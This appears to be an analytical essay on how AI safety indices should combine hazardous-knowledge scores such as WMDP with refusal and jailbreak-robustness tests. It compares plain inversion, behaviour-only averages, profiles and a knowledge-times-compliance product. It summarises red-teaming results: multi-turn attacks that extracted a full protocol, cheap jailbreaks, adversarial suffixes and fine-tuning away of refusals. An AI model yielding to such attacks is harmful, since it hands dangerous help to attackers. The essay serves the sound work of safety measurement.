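The 26 chat models are all open models from 2024 or earlier, and few developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge from them. A reader called shash42, commenting on adamk, Ren and colleagues' (2024) summary of the study, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, argued that the correlations reflect past development more than the tests themselves. If developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their strongest models, the WMDP correlation could turn positive. Someone could also shift it by choosing which models to include.

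adamk, one of the researchers, agreed that the correlations depend on the models and needn't persist. They make most sense, adamk replied, among models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even within one family. This weakens any claim that WMDP is permanently safe from safetywashing. It doesn't weaken the argument for rewarding unlearning, since a positive correlation of that kind would mean that many developers had done it.

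*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarizes test results from more recent frontier models. WMDP chemistry scores rose slightly over a year and varied little between models. Refusal rates for harmful chemistry requests varied much more, with 30% of the models refusing over 80% of requests and 25% refusing fewer than 40%. An index that averaged inverted WMDP chemistry scores with those refusal rates would therefore rank models mostly by refusal rate.

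Low variation in scores across models isn't necessarily a fault in a test. In the discussion of the *Bitter Lesson* post, adamk pointed out that a targeted safety method will often stand out on such a test. If most frontier models have similar WMDP scores, a model whose score dropped 40 points after unlearning would be easy to spot. Until a developer lowers a model's score this way, the inverted score adds roughly the same amount to every model's average.

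### Inversion also rewards weak models

The main objection to inverting the score is that the result doesn't show whether a developer removed dangerous knowledge or the model never had it. The correlations make this objection hard to dismiss. A rank correlation of −87.5% means that the capabilities ranking accounts for about 77% of the variation in the inverted biology ranking, so across ordinary models, an inverted WMDP score mostly measures how weak the models are.

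Zephyr-7B has a higher inverted biology score than GPT-4, 36.3 compared with 17.8, although nobody had removed any biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B. A random guesser would score 75, higher than Yi-34B's 69.3 after unlearning, although Yi-34B still answers 70.6% of MMLU questions correctly and the guesser would answer only 25% correctly.

Adding a behavioural test may not help. If the graders count every unhelpful answer as safe, a model that writes only gibberish scores 1 for behaviour and 0.75 for inverted WMDP. Its average of 0.875 is higher than the 0.825 that Heron gets even after unlearning.

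### Comparing like with like

One reply is to compare only versions of the same model, as Li and colleagues did. That works for judging an unlearning method, but not for a public index, which usually compares different companies' models. Comparing models within a family doesn't solve the problem either. The Qwen-1.5 chat models in the Safetywashing study had capabilities scores from −7.56 to 2.46, about four fifths of the range across all 26 models, so inversion would still tend to favour the smallest Qwen.

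Ren and colleagues also doubt that researchers will keep to a rule about holding the model constant. Early work on how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures used measures that controlled for ability, but later work moved away from them. They worry that a popular test creates pressure to raise scores by making models more capable. On inverted WMDP, the incentive is instead to test a smaller or weaker model. Companies have commercial reasons not to weaken their main products, so the rule may be easier to keep here, although a developer could still choose a weak model to represent it in an index.

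### Controlling for ability

Another reply is to adjust the score for what a model's general ability would predict. Ren and colleagues prefer tests that already control for ability, such as tests of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. On MMLU, once oriented so that higher is safer, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy among chat models. For calibration error, which leaves out the part of the score that depends on accuracy, the correlation was only 20.1%.

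A rough equivalent for hazardous knowledge is MMLU accuracy minus WMDP biology accuracy. A high result means a model knows less hazardous biology than its general knowledge would suggest. The table applies this to Li and colleagues' results, including those for three older unlearning methods (SCRUB, SSD and LLMU) that they tried on Zephyr-7B.

| Model | Inverted WMDP biology | MMLU minus WMDP biology |
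|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Yi-34B, after RMU | 69.3 | 39.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, after RMU | 68.8 | 25.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, after RMU | 66.0 | 33.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, after SCRUB | 56.2 | 7.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, after SSD | 49.8 | −9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after LLMU | 40.5 | −14.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 36.3 | −5.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 25.2 | −6.6 |
| Yi-34B, original | 24.7 | −2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 17.8 | 1.2 |

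The adjustment removes the guesser's advantage and puts the three RMU models well ahead of everything else. It also shows that SSD and LLMU, which look like improvements under plain inversion, removed more general knowledge than hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B. SCRUB still gains from the adjustment, even though Zephyr-7B's MT-Bench score fell from 7.33 to 1.43, so a test of general usefulness is still needed.

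Subtraction assumes that each extra point on MMLU should come with an extra point on WMDP. A better version would estimate the relationship from many models and score each model by its distance from the prediction. Either way, the adjusted score no longer measures how dangerous a model is. GPT-4 gets a better adjusted score than the original Zephyr-7B (1.2 versus −5.6), although it answers far more of the hazardous biology questions correctly. The adjustment is a fair way to judge developers because it rewards them for selectively removing hazardous knowledge, but it is a poor estimate of what an attacker could learn.

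### Accepting that weaker models are safer

A defender of plain inversion can argue that a model that only guesses should score 75, because it couldn't help anyone build a weapon. A model that knows no virology is less useful to an attacker who has defeated every safeguard than one that knows a lot, no matter why it lacks the knowledge. This argument is most persuasive for models with public weights, where users can train refusals away.

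The reply is consistent, but it fits poorly with the aim of rewarding safety work. Ren and colleagues want safety research to improve safety relative to general ability, and releasing a weaker model doesn't do that. They also note that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, so an index that covers both accidents and misuse can't always treat ignorance as safety.

Plain inversion is therefore reasonable if readers use the index to find which model would be least useful to an attacker who had got past its refusals, but it misleads readers who want to know which developer has done the most to make its models safe.

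adamk and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two uses of a test. Researchers try to raise their scores on "hill-climbing" benchmarks, while "diagnostic" benchmarks show whether a model has reached some level of capability. The Safetywashing study is about hill-climbing benchmarks. Inverted WMDP fits that role when researchers compare ways of unlearning, but a ranking of different companies' models uses it more like a diagnosis, and the study's case for inversion doesn't automatically carry over.

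### The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index

The Center for AI Safety, which helped create WMDP, now publishes a Risk Index that averages six tests. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the index runs from 0 to 100 and lower is safer, so the protective scores are the ones that need reversing.

The six tests cover:

- answers to dual-use biology questions, meaning questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, from the refusal set of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)
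- resistance to jailbreaks, from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark
- overconfidence on difficult academic questions, from Humanity's Last Exam
- willingness to give false answers under pressure, from MASK
- deceptive strategies in text-based scenarios, from Machiavelli
- intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games, from TextQuests Harm

The newsletter describes Agent Red Teaming as a measure of robustness, so the index has to use something like the rate of successful attacks for that test. Anyone rebuilding the average from published robustness scores would need to invert those scores first.

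WMDP isn't one of the six components. The closest is the VCT refusal set, which the newsletter describes as measuring a model's "usefulness at answering dual-use biology questions". That differs from ordinary VCT accuracy, which measures virology knowledge. A model could do well on the refusal set because it declines the questions or because it doesn't know the answers.

The newsletter gives no scoring formula, and the component's name alone isn't enough to classify it as a hazard-knowledge score or a refusal rate. Suppose Heron refuses 70 of 100 such questions and answers 24 of the other 30 correctly, while a weaker model refuses none and also gets 24 right. Both score 24 if the component counts correct answers, but if it counts questions that a model doesn't refuse, Heron scores 30 and the weaker model scores 100. Counting correct answers is close to multiplying knowledge by willingness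 to help, not averaging them.

FORTRESS, a misuse test run by Scale Labs, measures useful help more directly. For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer contains information an attacker could act on. Three AI judges vote on each question, and the harm score is the share of "yes" verdicts. FORTRESS also measures how often a model refuses 500 harmless prompts, so a model can't do well on both measures by refusing everything.

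When the Risk Index launched in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked as the safest frontier model, with a score of 33.6, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth. Both were very capable: Gemini 3 Pro led the Center's text and vision capability rankings, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second place on both. Such a wide gap in risk would be less likely if the index mostly penalized ability, as inverted WMDP does. This comparison doesn't settle the point, because it covers only two models and five of the index's six components measure something other than biology.

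If the weights are equal, each component supplies a sixth of the total, so a 30-point drop in a model's VCT score would improve its index by 5 points. An equal rise in overconfidence on exam questions would cancel that improvement. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, criticises measures that, like this one, ignore the severity of harm. It found that 79% of the benchmarks reduce safety to pass-or-fail rates, and warns that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. Similarly, a score of 33.6 shouldn't be read as a 33.6% probability.

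## The case for keeping dangerous knowledge out of the safety average

Some index makers never average hazard-knowledge scores with protective scores, which avoids both the sign error and the reward for weak models. An index can leave out the knowledge tests and average only tests of how a model behaves, or it can publish a profile that reports knowledge and behaviour separately.

### HELM Safety averages behaviour only

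HELM Safety is a public leaderboard from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, combined five existing tests to cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception:

- HarmBench has 321 harmful requests, some of them about making chemical weapons.
- SimpleSafetyTests has 100 short requests that are obviously unsafe.
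- Anthropic Red Team has 38,961 attempts to provoke harmful answers.
- XSTest has 450 prompts, which mix harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer process.
- BBQ has 58,492 multiple-choice questions that show whether a model falls back on social stereotypes.

Two AI models grade the answers on the first four tests, and BBQ uses plain accuracy. The overall score is the mean of the five results, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher score is safer on all five tests, so no scores need inverting.

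None of the five measures what a model knows about weapons. HarmBench's chemical weapons requests come closest, but a model gets credit on them for not helping, regardless of what it knows.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI companies, lists these HELM Safety scores from 31 May 2026:

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest | Printed average |
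|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
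| Mistral Large 3 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Gemini's printed average leaves out its BBQ score of 0.00. With all five tests included, its average would be 0.70, and it would drop from joint fourth to seventh. BBQ questions have three options, so random guessing would score about 0.33, and a zero probably means something went wrong in the scoring. Leaving it out is defensible, but the table has no note about the omission.

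A behaviour-only average can still guard against useless models. A model that refused everything could get full marks on three of the tests, but it would score 0 on BBQ and lose marks on XSTest's harmless prompts, so its average would stay below 0.8. GLM 5.1's XSTest score of 0.46 suggests that it refuses many harmless requests. Under plain inversion, a model that wrote only gibberish could score higher than the hypothetical Heron.

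BenchLM, a website that ranks language models, displays scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, but excludes them from its overall ranking. A model's WMDP score therefore neither raises nor lowers its rank.

### Grading companies on whether they test

The Future of Life Institute uses HELM Safety as one piece of evidence among many. The Summer 2026 edition of its index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts review the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each domain, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3.

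The Current Harms domain includes HELM Safety; AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model appropriately refuses requests, using a set of 5,694; TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark; and the six tests behind the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index. Dangerous capabilities come under a separate domain, Risk Assessment, where the indicator covers whether and how well a company tests for them before release.

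The entry for xAI, for example, records that the company ran WMDP and VCT on Grok 4.1 but gives neither score. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and the experts gave OpenAI a C+ for Risk Assessment. DeepSeek got an F, and its entry mentions no biological or chemical testing.

If the index inverted the score so that dangerous knowledge counted against a company, a company that suspected its model had too much of it would have a reason to test less or publish less. Grading companies on their testing instead removes that reason, although it gives no direct credit for unlearning.

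Dangerous knowledge can still affect the grades through the experts' judgement. The guidance for an A in Risk Assessment lists both excellent evaluations and "no serious harm potential". One expert could mark OpenAI down because GPT-5.5 is so capable, while another could mark it up for finding this out. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any expert counted such knowledge for or against a company.

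The evidence sheets also mix HELM Safety, on which higher scores are better, with the Center for AI Safety's tests, on which lower scores are better. The institute defines one of the latter tests, VCT Refusal, as the rate at which models refuse hazardous virology questions, which would make higher scores safer. Yet it averages those scores with others on which lower is better. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 42.3, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 both score 100.

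The numbers make more sense as the share of questions a model didn't refuse. They are unlikely to be the share answered correctly, since two models would then have perfect scores on expert-level virology. Experts can probably work this out, but a program that followed the printed definition would give the test the wrong sign.

### What a behaviour-only average misses

If further training raised Heron's WMDP accuracy from 0.75 to 0.85, an index based on its refusal rate would stay at 0.95, even though someone who got past the refusals would have an assistant with more dangerous knowledge.

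OpenAI's recent models show the same pattern. The Future of Life Institute recorded a HELM Safety average of 0.98 for GPT-5 in November 2025, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.97 the following May. According to the institute's winter grading sheet, OpenAI was tracking GPT-5's cybersecurity abilities only as part of its ongoing monitoring. By the summer edition, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as "High" in that area too, citing gains in finding and exploiting software flaws. The HELM average fell only slightly, mostly because of XSTest.

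This matters because safeguards do fail. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not break.

Models with public weights are a harder case. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 has the highest AIR-Bench score in the Future of Life Institute's table, 0.94. But Z.ai publishes the weights of its frontier model without tamper-resistant safeguards, so that score doesn't apply to a copy that someone has trained not to refuse.

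Those who favour leaving dangerous knowledge out can answer that an average of behaviour scores was never meant to cover it. Kaiyom and colleagues write that HELM Safety can't designate a model as safe, and the Future of Life Institute calls benchmark performance a floor. A separate capability index, such as SecureBio's, can track knowledge. That works if people look at both indices, but many will see only the ranking with "safety" in its name.

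Those who would keep dangerous knowledge out of the safety average can also argue that the remedy for weak safeguards is a tougher test of safeguards. Kaiyom and colleagues reran HarmBench with added nonsense text that an automated search had found to work as a jailbreak. Scores fell by an average of about 26% across nine models. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 0.633 to 0.281, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped only from 0.981 to 0.879. An index that used the second set of scores would reflect how easily each model can be jailbroken, without a knowledge test.

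This reply is good for models available only through a company's interface, but much weaker for downloadable models. If an index ranks both kinds together, leaving out dangerous knowledge makes the downloadable ones look safer than they are.

### FUSE measures three stages of misuse

A profile, which reports each score separately, keeps the knowledge score visible. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide an attack into three stages: finding out what a model knows, getting past its refusals, and obtaining an answer detailed enough to use. They measured all three in biology and chemistry on twelve commercial models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi families.

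For knowledge, each model answered 3,773 multiple-choice questions with four options. Jin and colleagues analysed the answers with item response theory, which takes the difficulty of each question into account. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's knowledge, *b* is the question's difficulty, and 0.25 is the chance of guessing right. A model whose knowledge equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, and a model one logit above it has about an 80% chance. The researchers set each question's difficulty from the share of the twelve models that got it right, then found the θ that best fits each model's answers. The average θ over all the models is zero.

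The method gives a margin of error for every estimate, but it ranks the models in nearly the same order as plain accuracy does. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.986 in biology and 1.000 in chemistry.

A bigger limitation is that only 304 of the 3,773 questions deal with specifically hazardous topics. Most of the rest are ordinary science questions, some of them from Chinese college entrance exams. Ranking the models on the 304 alone gives nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93), so FUSE's knowledge score is a reasonable guide to hazardous knowledge, though it also largely measures general scientific ability.

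To measure defence, an attacking AI held a five-round conversation with the model in each of 298 scenarios, adapting its requests to the replies. GPT-4o-mini then graded the conversation from 0 to 100, with separate marks for recognising the manipulation, limiting dangerous details, staying coherent and resisting to the end. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 54 in one scenario. It refused the opening request, so a test with only one request would have recorded a refusal, but by the fifth round it had supplied a complete technical protocol.

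To measure harm, the researchers asked each model 200 open-ended questions. They report the non-compliance rate (the share of questions that got a refusal or no reply) and the average severity of the remaining answers. Severity depends on how complete, practicable and original an answer is, and on how easily someone could get the materials. Average severity means little without the non-compliance rate, because a model that gave one dangerous answer and didn't answer the other 199 questions could have the same average as a model that answered all 200.

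The table shows five of the twelve profiles. Higher values mean more danger for knowledge and severity, but more safety for defence and non-compliance.

| Model | Biology knowledge | Chemistry knowledge | Defence | Non-compliance | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −2.05 | −4.09 | 65.3 | 0.0% | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.59 | 1.21 | 96.3 | 12.0% | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.82 | 0.45 | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 |
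| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 99.6 | 23.0% | 75.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.37 | 1.11 | 99.6 | 18.0% | 78.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.8 have the same defence score, so an index based on defence alone would treat them as equally safe. But Opus 4.8 answered fewer biology questions correctly than Opus 4.5 (78.4% against 84.7%) and more chemistry questions (78.6% against 71.2%), a difference that someone worried about chemical weapons would want to know about.

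### Can the parts be added up?

Jin and colleagues argue against adding these entries together because they have different units. Knowledge is measured in logits, defence and severity are sums of a judge's marks, and non-compliance is a proportion.

Makers of composite indices routinely combine unlike units by rescaling them first, so a difference in units doesn't by itself rule out averaging. But rescaling doesn't establish how many points of defence should make up for one logit of knowledge. With equally weighted z-scores, one standard deviation of knowledge offsets one standard deviation of defence. The exchange rate between points and logits therefore depends on the spread of scores among the twelve models tested, and adding a thirteenth model would change it.

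Jin and colleagues do combine two of the entries, multiplying the compliance rate by the severity of the answers to get an expected harm per question. That product has a clear meaning because both factors describe replies to the same 200 questions, but it is measured in judge's marks and isn't a probability of real-world harm.

Combining the stages into a single number loses information because their scores are only moderately correlated. The rank correlation is 0.557 between knowledge and defence, 0.469 between knowledge and severity, and 0.326 between defence and severity. For example, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost identical knowledge scores, but their defence scores are 29.7 points apart.

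Twelve models are too few to settle how closely the stages are related. The 95% interval for the correlation between knowledge and defence runs from 0.02 to 0.88, and none of the three correlations is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Jin and colleagues therefore claim only that the stages aren't redundant, not that they are independent.

If the positive correlation between knowledge and defence is real, averaging defence with inverted knowledge is a problem, because models that know more tend to score higher on the first and lower on the second. Between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5.5, accuracy on the biology questions rose from 66.6% to 88.2%, and defence in the biology scenarios rose from 66.2 to 95.8. An equal-weight average of inverted accuracy and defence would have risen only from 49.8 to 53.8 over those three years, even though the models came to know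 much more and became much harder to manipulate.

A small cybersecurity trial gives some support for leaving knowledge out of the average. Three older models all scored between 98.7% and 100% on 75 knowledge questions, while their defence scores ranged from 31.6 to 61.2. A knowledge test that every model passes can't help anyone choose between them, though a harder test might.

### Filters outside the model

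A company can also block a reply with a filter between the model and the user. Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.8 returned empty replies in 67.8% to 78.6% of the turns in the defence conversations. The rate was 15% for GPT-5.4, 28% for GPT-5.5, and below 3% for the other seven models. Jin and colleagues think outside filters are the likely cause, because the empty replies came without an error message.

FUSE scores an empty reply as a near-perfect defence. When the researchers counted only conversations with at least one visible reply, Claude Opus 4's defence score fell from 89.9 to 72.8. Opus 4.5 and 4.8 still scored above 98, but those scores covered only a minority of the conversations. Nobody knows how these two models would have behaved in the rest without a filter.

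The ranking of models by expected harm also depends on how empty replies are scored. If they count as safe, Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest expected harm of the twelve models, at 58.3. If the researchers instead assume that each missing answer would have been as severe as the model's other answers, Claude Opus 4.5 rises to 73.0 and GPT-5.5 has the lowest expected harm, at 66.3.

Any behaviour test run through a company's interface has this difficulty, including those in a behaviour-only average. The filter is part of the product for ordinary customers and should count for them. But it offers no protection if someone steals the weights, and Jin and colleagues point out that a provider can switch it off or set it differently for different customers.

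Filters may distort the knowledge score, because FUSE marks an empty reply to a knowledge question as wrong. Jin and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but it could partly explain why Opus 4.8 scored lower in biology than Opus 4.5.

### How well the AI judge agrees with experts

Three specialists in chemical and biological safety graded 50 of the defence conversations and 50 of the harmful answers without seeing the model's name or the AI judge's marks. They agreed closely, at 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for severity, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge ranked the items in a broadly similar order to the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for severity.

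The judge's marks were higher than the experts' by an average of 23.8 points for defence and 18.4 for severity. For defence, the judge's typical mark was only 3.5 points too high in conversations that most of the experts considered safe, but 46 points too high in those they considered unsafe. FUSE therefore probably overrates the models with the weakest defence, and the true gaps between models may be wider than the published ones.

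The severity scores are less reliable. GPT-4o-mini marked answers from GPT models 7.9 points above the average of five other AI judges, while for the other model families the difference was 1.4 to 2.6 points. All twelve severity scores lie within 8.6 points of each other, so the choice of judge could easily change their order. Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. That seems fair for defence, where the other judges rank the twelve models in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.988), but for severity the correlation is 0.776.

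### Choosing between two profiles

One objection to a profile is that it doesn't tell a buyer or a regulator which model to pick. The choice is easy when one model is at least as safe as another on every entry, but this is rare among the FUSE models. If each model's biology and chemistry knowledge are averaged into one entry, only 8 of the 66 pairs meet this condition. In the other 58, each model is safer than the other on at least one entry.

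Leaving out dangerous knowledge raises the number of pairs with a clear winner to 19. In each of the 11 additional pairs, the model that behaves better also has more dangerous knowledge, so leaving it out removes the only score that favors the other model.

A defender of profiles can reply that someone has to weigh the scores either way, and that an average only hides who did it. Also, no single weighting suits every reader. A company that wants a chatbot for its customers should care most about defence and non-compliance, whereas a regulator considering the release of a model's weights should care more about knowledge. Jin and colleagues advise buyers to look at non-compliance, severity and expected harm together, and to check how much of the non-compliance comes from refusals the model wrote itself.

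Minimum standards are another way to decide without setting an exchange rate. A buyer might require a defence score of at least 90 and then compare the models that pass on severity. Five of the twelve would pass, and Claude Opus 4 would miss by 0.1 points, well within the margin of error. The buyer would also have to account for which scale the threshold uses, because the AI judge gives higher scores than the experts do.

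Publishing a profile also does not stop other people from averaging its unadjusted entries and making the sign error the profile was meant to avoid.

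## The case for multiplying knowledge by willingness to help

Someone who wants a single number can avoid the trade-offs of an average by multiplying a model's knowledge by its willingness to help. The argument for this product rule is that misuse requires both. An attacker gains little from a model that knows virology but won't discuss it, or from one that tries to help but gets the science wrong.

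An average can't represent this, because it lets one score make up for the other at a fixed rate. The hypothetical Heron has a WMDP accuracy of 0.75 and a compliance rate of 0.05. Another hypothetical model, Plover, has an accuracy of 0.40 and a compliance rate of 0.35. Averaging inverted accuracy with the refusal rate gives Heron 0.60 and Plover 0.625, so Plover scores as slightly safer even though it helps with seven times as many harmful requests.

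### Deriving the product rule

The chance that a model answers a harmful question correctly is the chance that it helps, multiplied by the chance that it is right when it helps. The compliance rate, *c*, estimates how often it helps. WMDP accuracy, *a*, estimates how often it is right, provided that the model does about as well on an attacker's questions as on the test. This gives

Risk = a × c

Heron's risk is 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375 and Plover's is 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14, so Plover is now almost four times as risky.

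The rule assumes that a model is no more likely to refuse questions it could answer correctly than ones it would get wrong. Epifantsev and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since their two small models were about as accurate on questions they had refused as on those they had always answered. Without the assumption, *a* and *c* only set bounds on the share of questions that a model answers both willingly and correctly. That share can't exceed the smaller score or fall below *a* + *c* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). It lies between 0 and 0.05 for Heron, and between 0 and 0.35 for Plover. Plover could be the safer model if it helped only with questions it gets wrong. This would be unlikely to happen by chance, but a developer who trains a model to refuse the topics it knows best is aiming for something close to it.

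The product rule also changes what developers gain from their safety work. Under the average, using unlearning to cut Heron's accuracy to 0.30 counted nine times as much as perfecting its refusals. Under the product rule, the same unlearning lowers Heron's risk from 0.0375 to 0.015, while perfect refusals lower it to zero. A one-point change in accuracy moves the risk by *c* points, so removing knowledge from a model that already refuses nearly everything earns little credit.

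### When one factor drops out

If attackers can strip a model's safeguards, as they can with downloadable (open-weight) models, *c* approaches 1 and the risk approaches *a*. An index should rank such models by dangerous knowledge alone, which gives the same order as plain inversion.

At the other extreme, all the models in a comparison may have about the same amount of dangerous knowledge. Their risk is then a constant multiplied by *c*, so a behaviour-only average would rank them just as well. The product rule therefore matters most for models that differ in both knowledge and compliance and whose safeguards attackers can only sometimes get past.

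A small extension covers the cases in between. If *b* is the chance that an attacker gets past the refusals altogether, then

Risk = a × (c + b × (1 − c))

This equals the ordinary product when *b* = 0 and *a* when *b* = 1. A 10% chance of a bypass raises Heron's risk from 0.0375 to 0.109. Once *b* exceeds about 23%, Heron becomes riskier than Plover because its greater knowledge outweighs its better refusals. People who disagree about whether to average or multiply may be disagreeing about *b*, which probably varies widely between companies.

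### FAR.AI's study of four models

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of both knowledge and willingness to help for OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are now old, but the paper shows in detail how to measure both factors.

The FAR.AI researchers wanted to know what each model could do without its safeguards. Companies keep the unprotected versions private, so the researchers instead measured accuracy on the WMDP chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused to answer. This accuracy is a lower bound on what the unprotected model knows, because better prompting might bring out more.

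To measure compliance, Bowen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones that sounded more like an attacker's requests. They then ran these through Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and kept the 39 it labelled unsafe. These covered topics such as poisons, nerve agents and explosives. An AI grader called StrongREJECT judged whether each model had helped.

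The table gives the results, which Bowen and colleagues report as approximate figures, with the product added.

| Model | WMDP chemistry accuracy | Compliance rate | Accuracy × compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | 0.35–0.38 |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | 0.07–0.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | 0.06–0.08 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | 0.05–0.07 |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same chemistry knowledge, so they would have looked equally dangerous on a knowledge test alone, even though GPT-4o was three to five times as likely to help. A refusal test alone would not have shown that o1 had much more knowledge than Gemini 1.5 Pro and would be more useful to anyone who stole its weights.

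The compliance rates are imprecise because they are based on only 39 requests. A rate of 10–15% means a model helped with about five requests, and the 95% interval for 5 out of 39 is roughly 6% to 27%. The gap between GPT-4o and the others is too large to be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rank the other three by compliance.

### Thresholds on each factor

Bowen and colleagues sorted the models into four groups, according to whether knowledge and compliance were each high or low, rather than multiplying the scores. In its summary of the study, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI puts the dividing lines at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance and calls both arbitrary.

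On these thresholds, GPT-4o is high on both knowledge and compliance, so OpenAI would need stronger safeguards before any deployment. o1 is high on knowledge but low on compliance, so it might be safe behind a company's interface if OpenAI secures the weights and prevents customers from training the refusals away. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are low on both, and Bowen and colleagues suggest that they might be safe even with public weights. If the accuracy threshold were 80%, all four would count as low on knowledge, but GPT-4o's compliance would still be a reason for concern about OpenAI's next, more capable model.

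The groups are more useful than the product for deciding what to fix. A product of 0.10 could come from a model with high accuracy that refuses most requests or from one with low accuracy that complies with all of them, and a developer should treat these differently. But the groups are crude near their thresholds. A model with 59% accuracy and 100% compliance would fall in a milder group than one with 61% accuracy and 21% compliance, even though the first model's product is more than four times as large (0.59 compared with 0.13).

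Bowen and colleagues also argue that developers should run both kinds of test, because tests should guide planning as well as show that the current model is safe. A developer whose model lacks dangerous knowledge today still needs to know whether its refusals work, because the next model may have that knowledge. A developer can show that the current model is safe by establishing either that it lacks dangerous knowledge or that it reliably refuses. The product rule has the same logic, since the risk is zero whenever one factor is zero.

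Outsiders often couldn't calculate the product from what companies published. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' reports in early 2025, OpenAI's report on o1 stood out for giving results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested for dangerous knowledge in versions of Claude that rarely refused, but didn't report the same tests on the released versions. Google did the reverse for Gemini 1.5.

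### What happens when the refusals are gone

Bowen and colleagues also tested the open-weight case directly by retraining five of Meta's Llama models to stop refusing. The table shows the models' accuracy on the WMDP chemistry questions and their compliance with the 39 unsafe requests, calculated here as 1 minus the refusal rate.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, retrained | Compliance, original | Compliance, retrained | Product, original | Product, retrained |
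|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.52 |

Retraining barely changed accuracy but raised compliance to at least 0.79, so the product is close to accuracy, as the rule predicts. The original Llama-3.1-8B looked much safer than Llama-3.3-70B, but most of that advantage disappeared when retraining reduced its refusals.

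The original products depend heavily on which harmful requests the testers choose. Bowen and colleagues also ran AdvBench, a set of more general harmful requests, on which Llama-3.1-70B refused 85% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B refused 69%. Those rates give products of 0.10 and 0.20, so Llama-3.1-70B is safer. With the chemistry requests, the products are 0.35 and 0.24, and the order reverses. An index of chemical weapons risk should use the chemistry requests, but many published refusal rates come from general sets like AdvBench.

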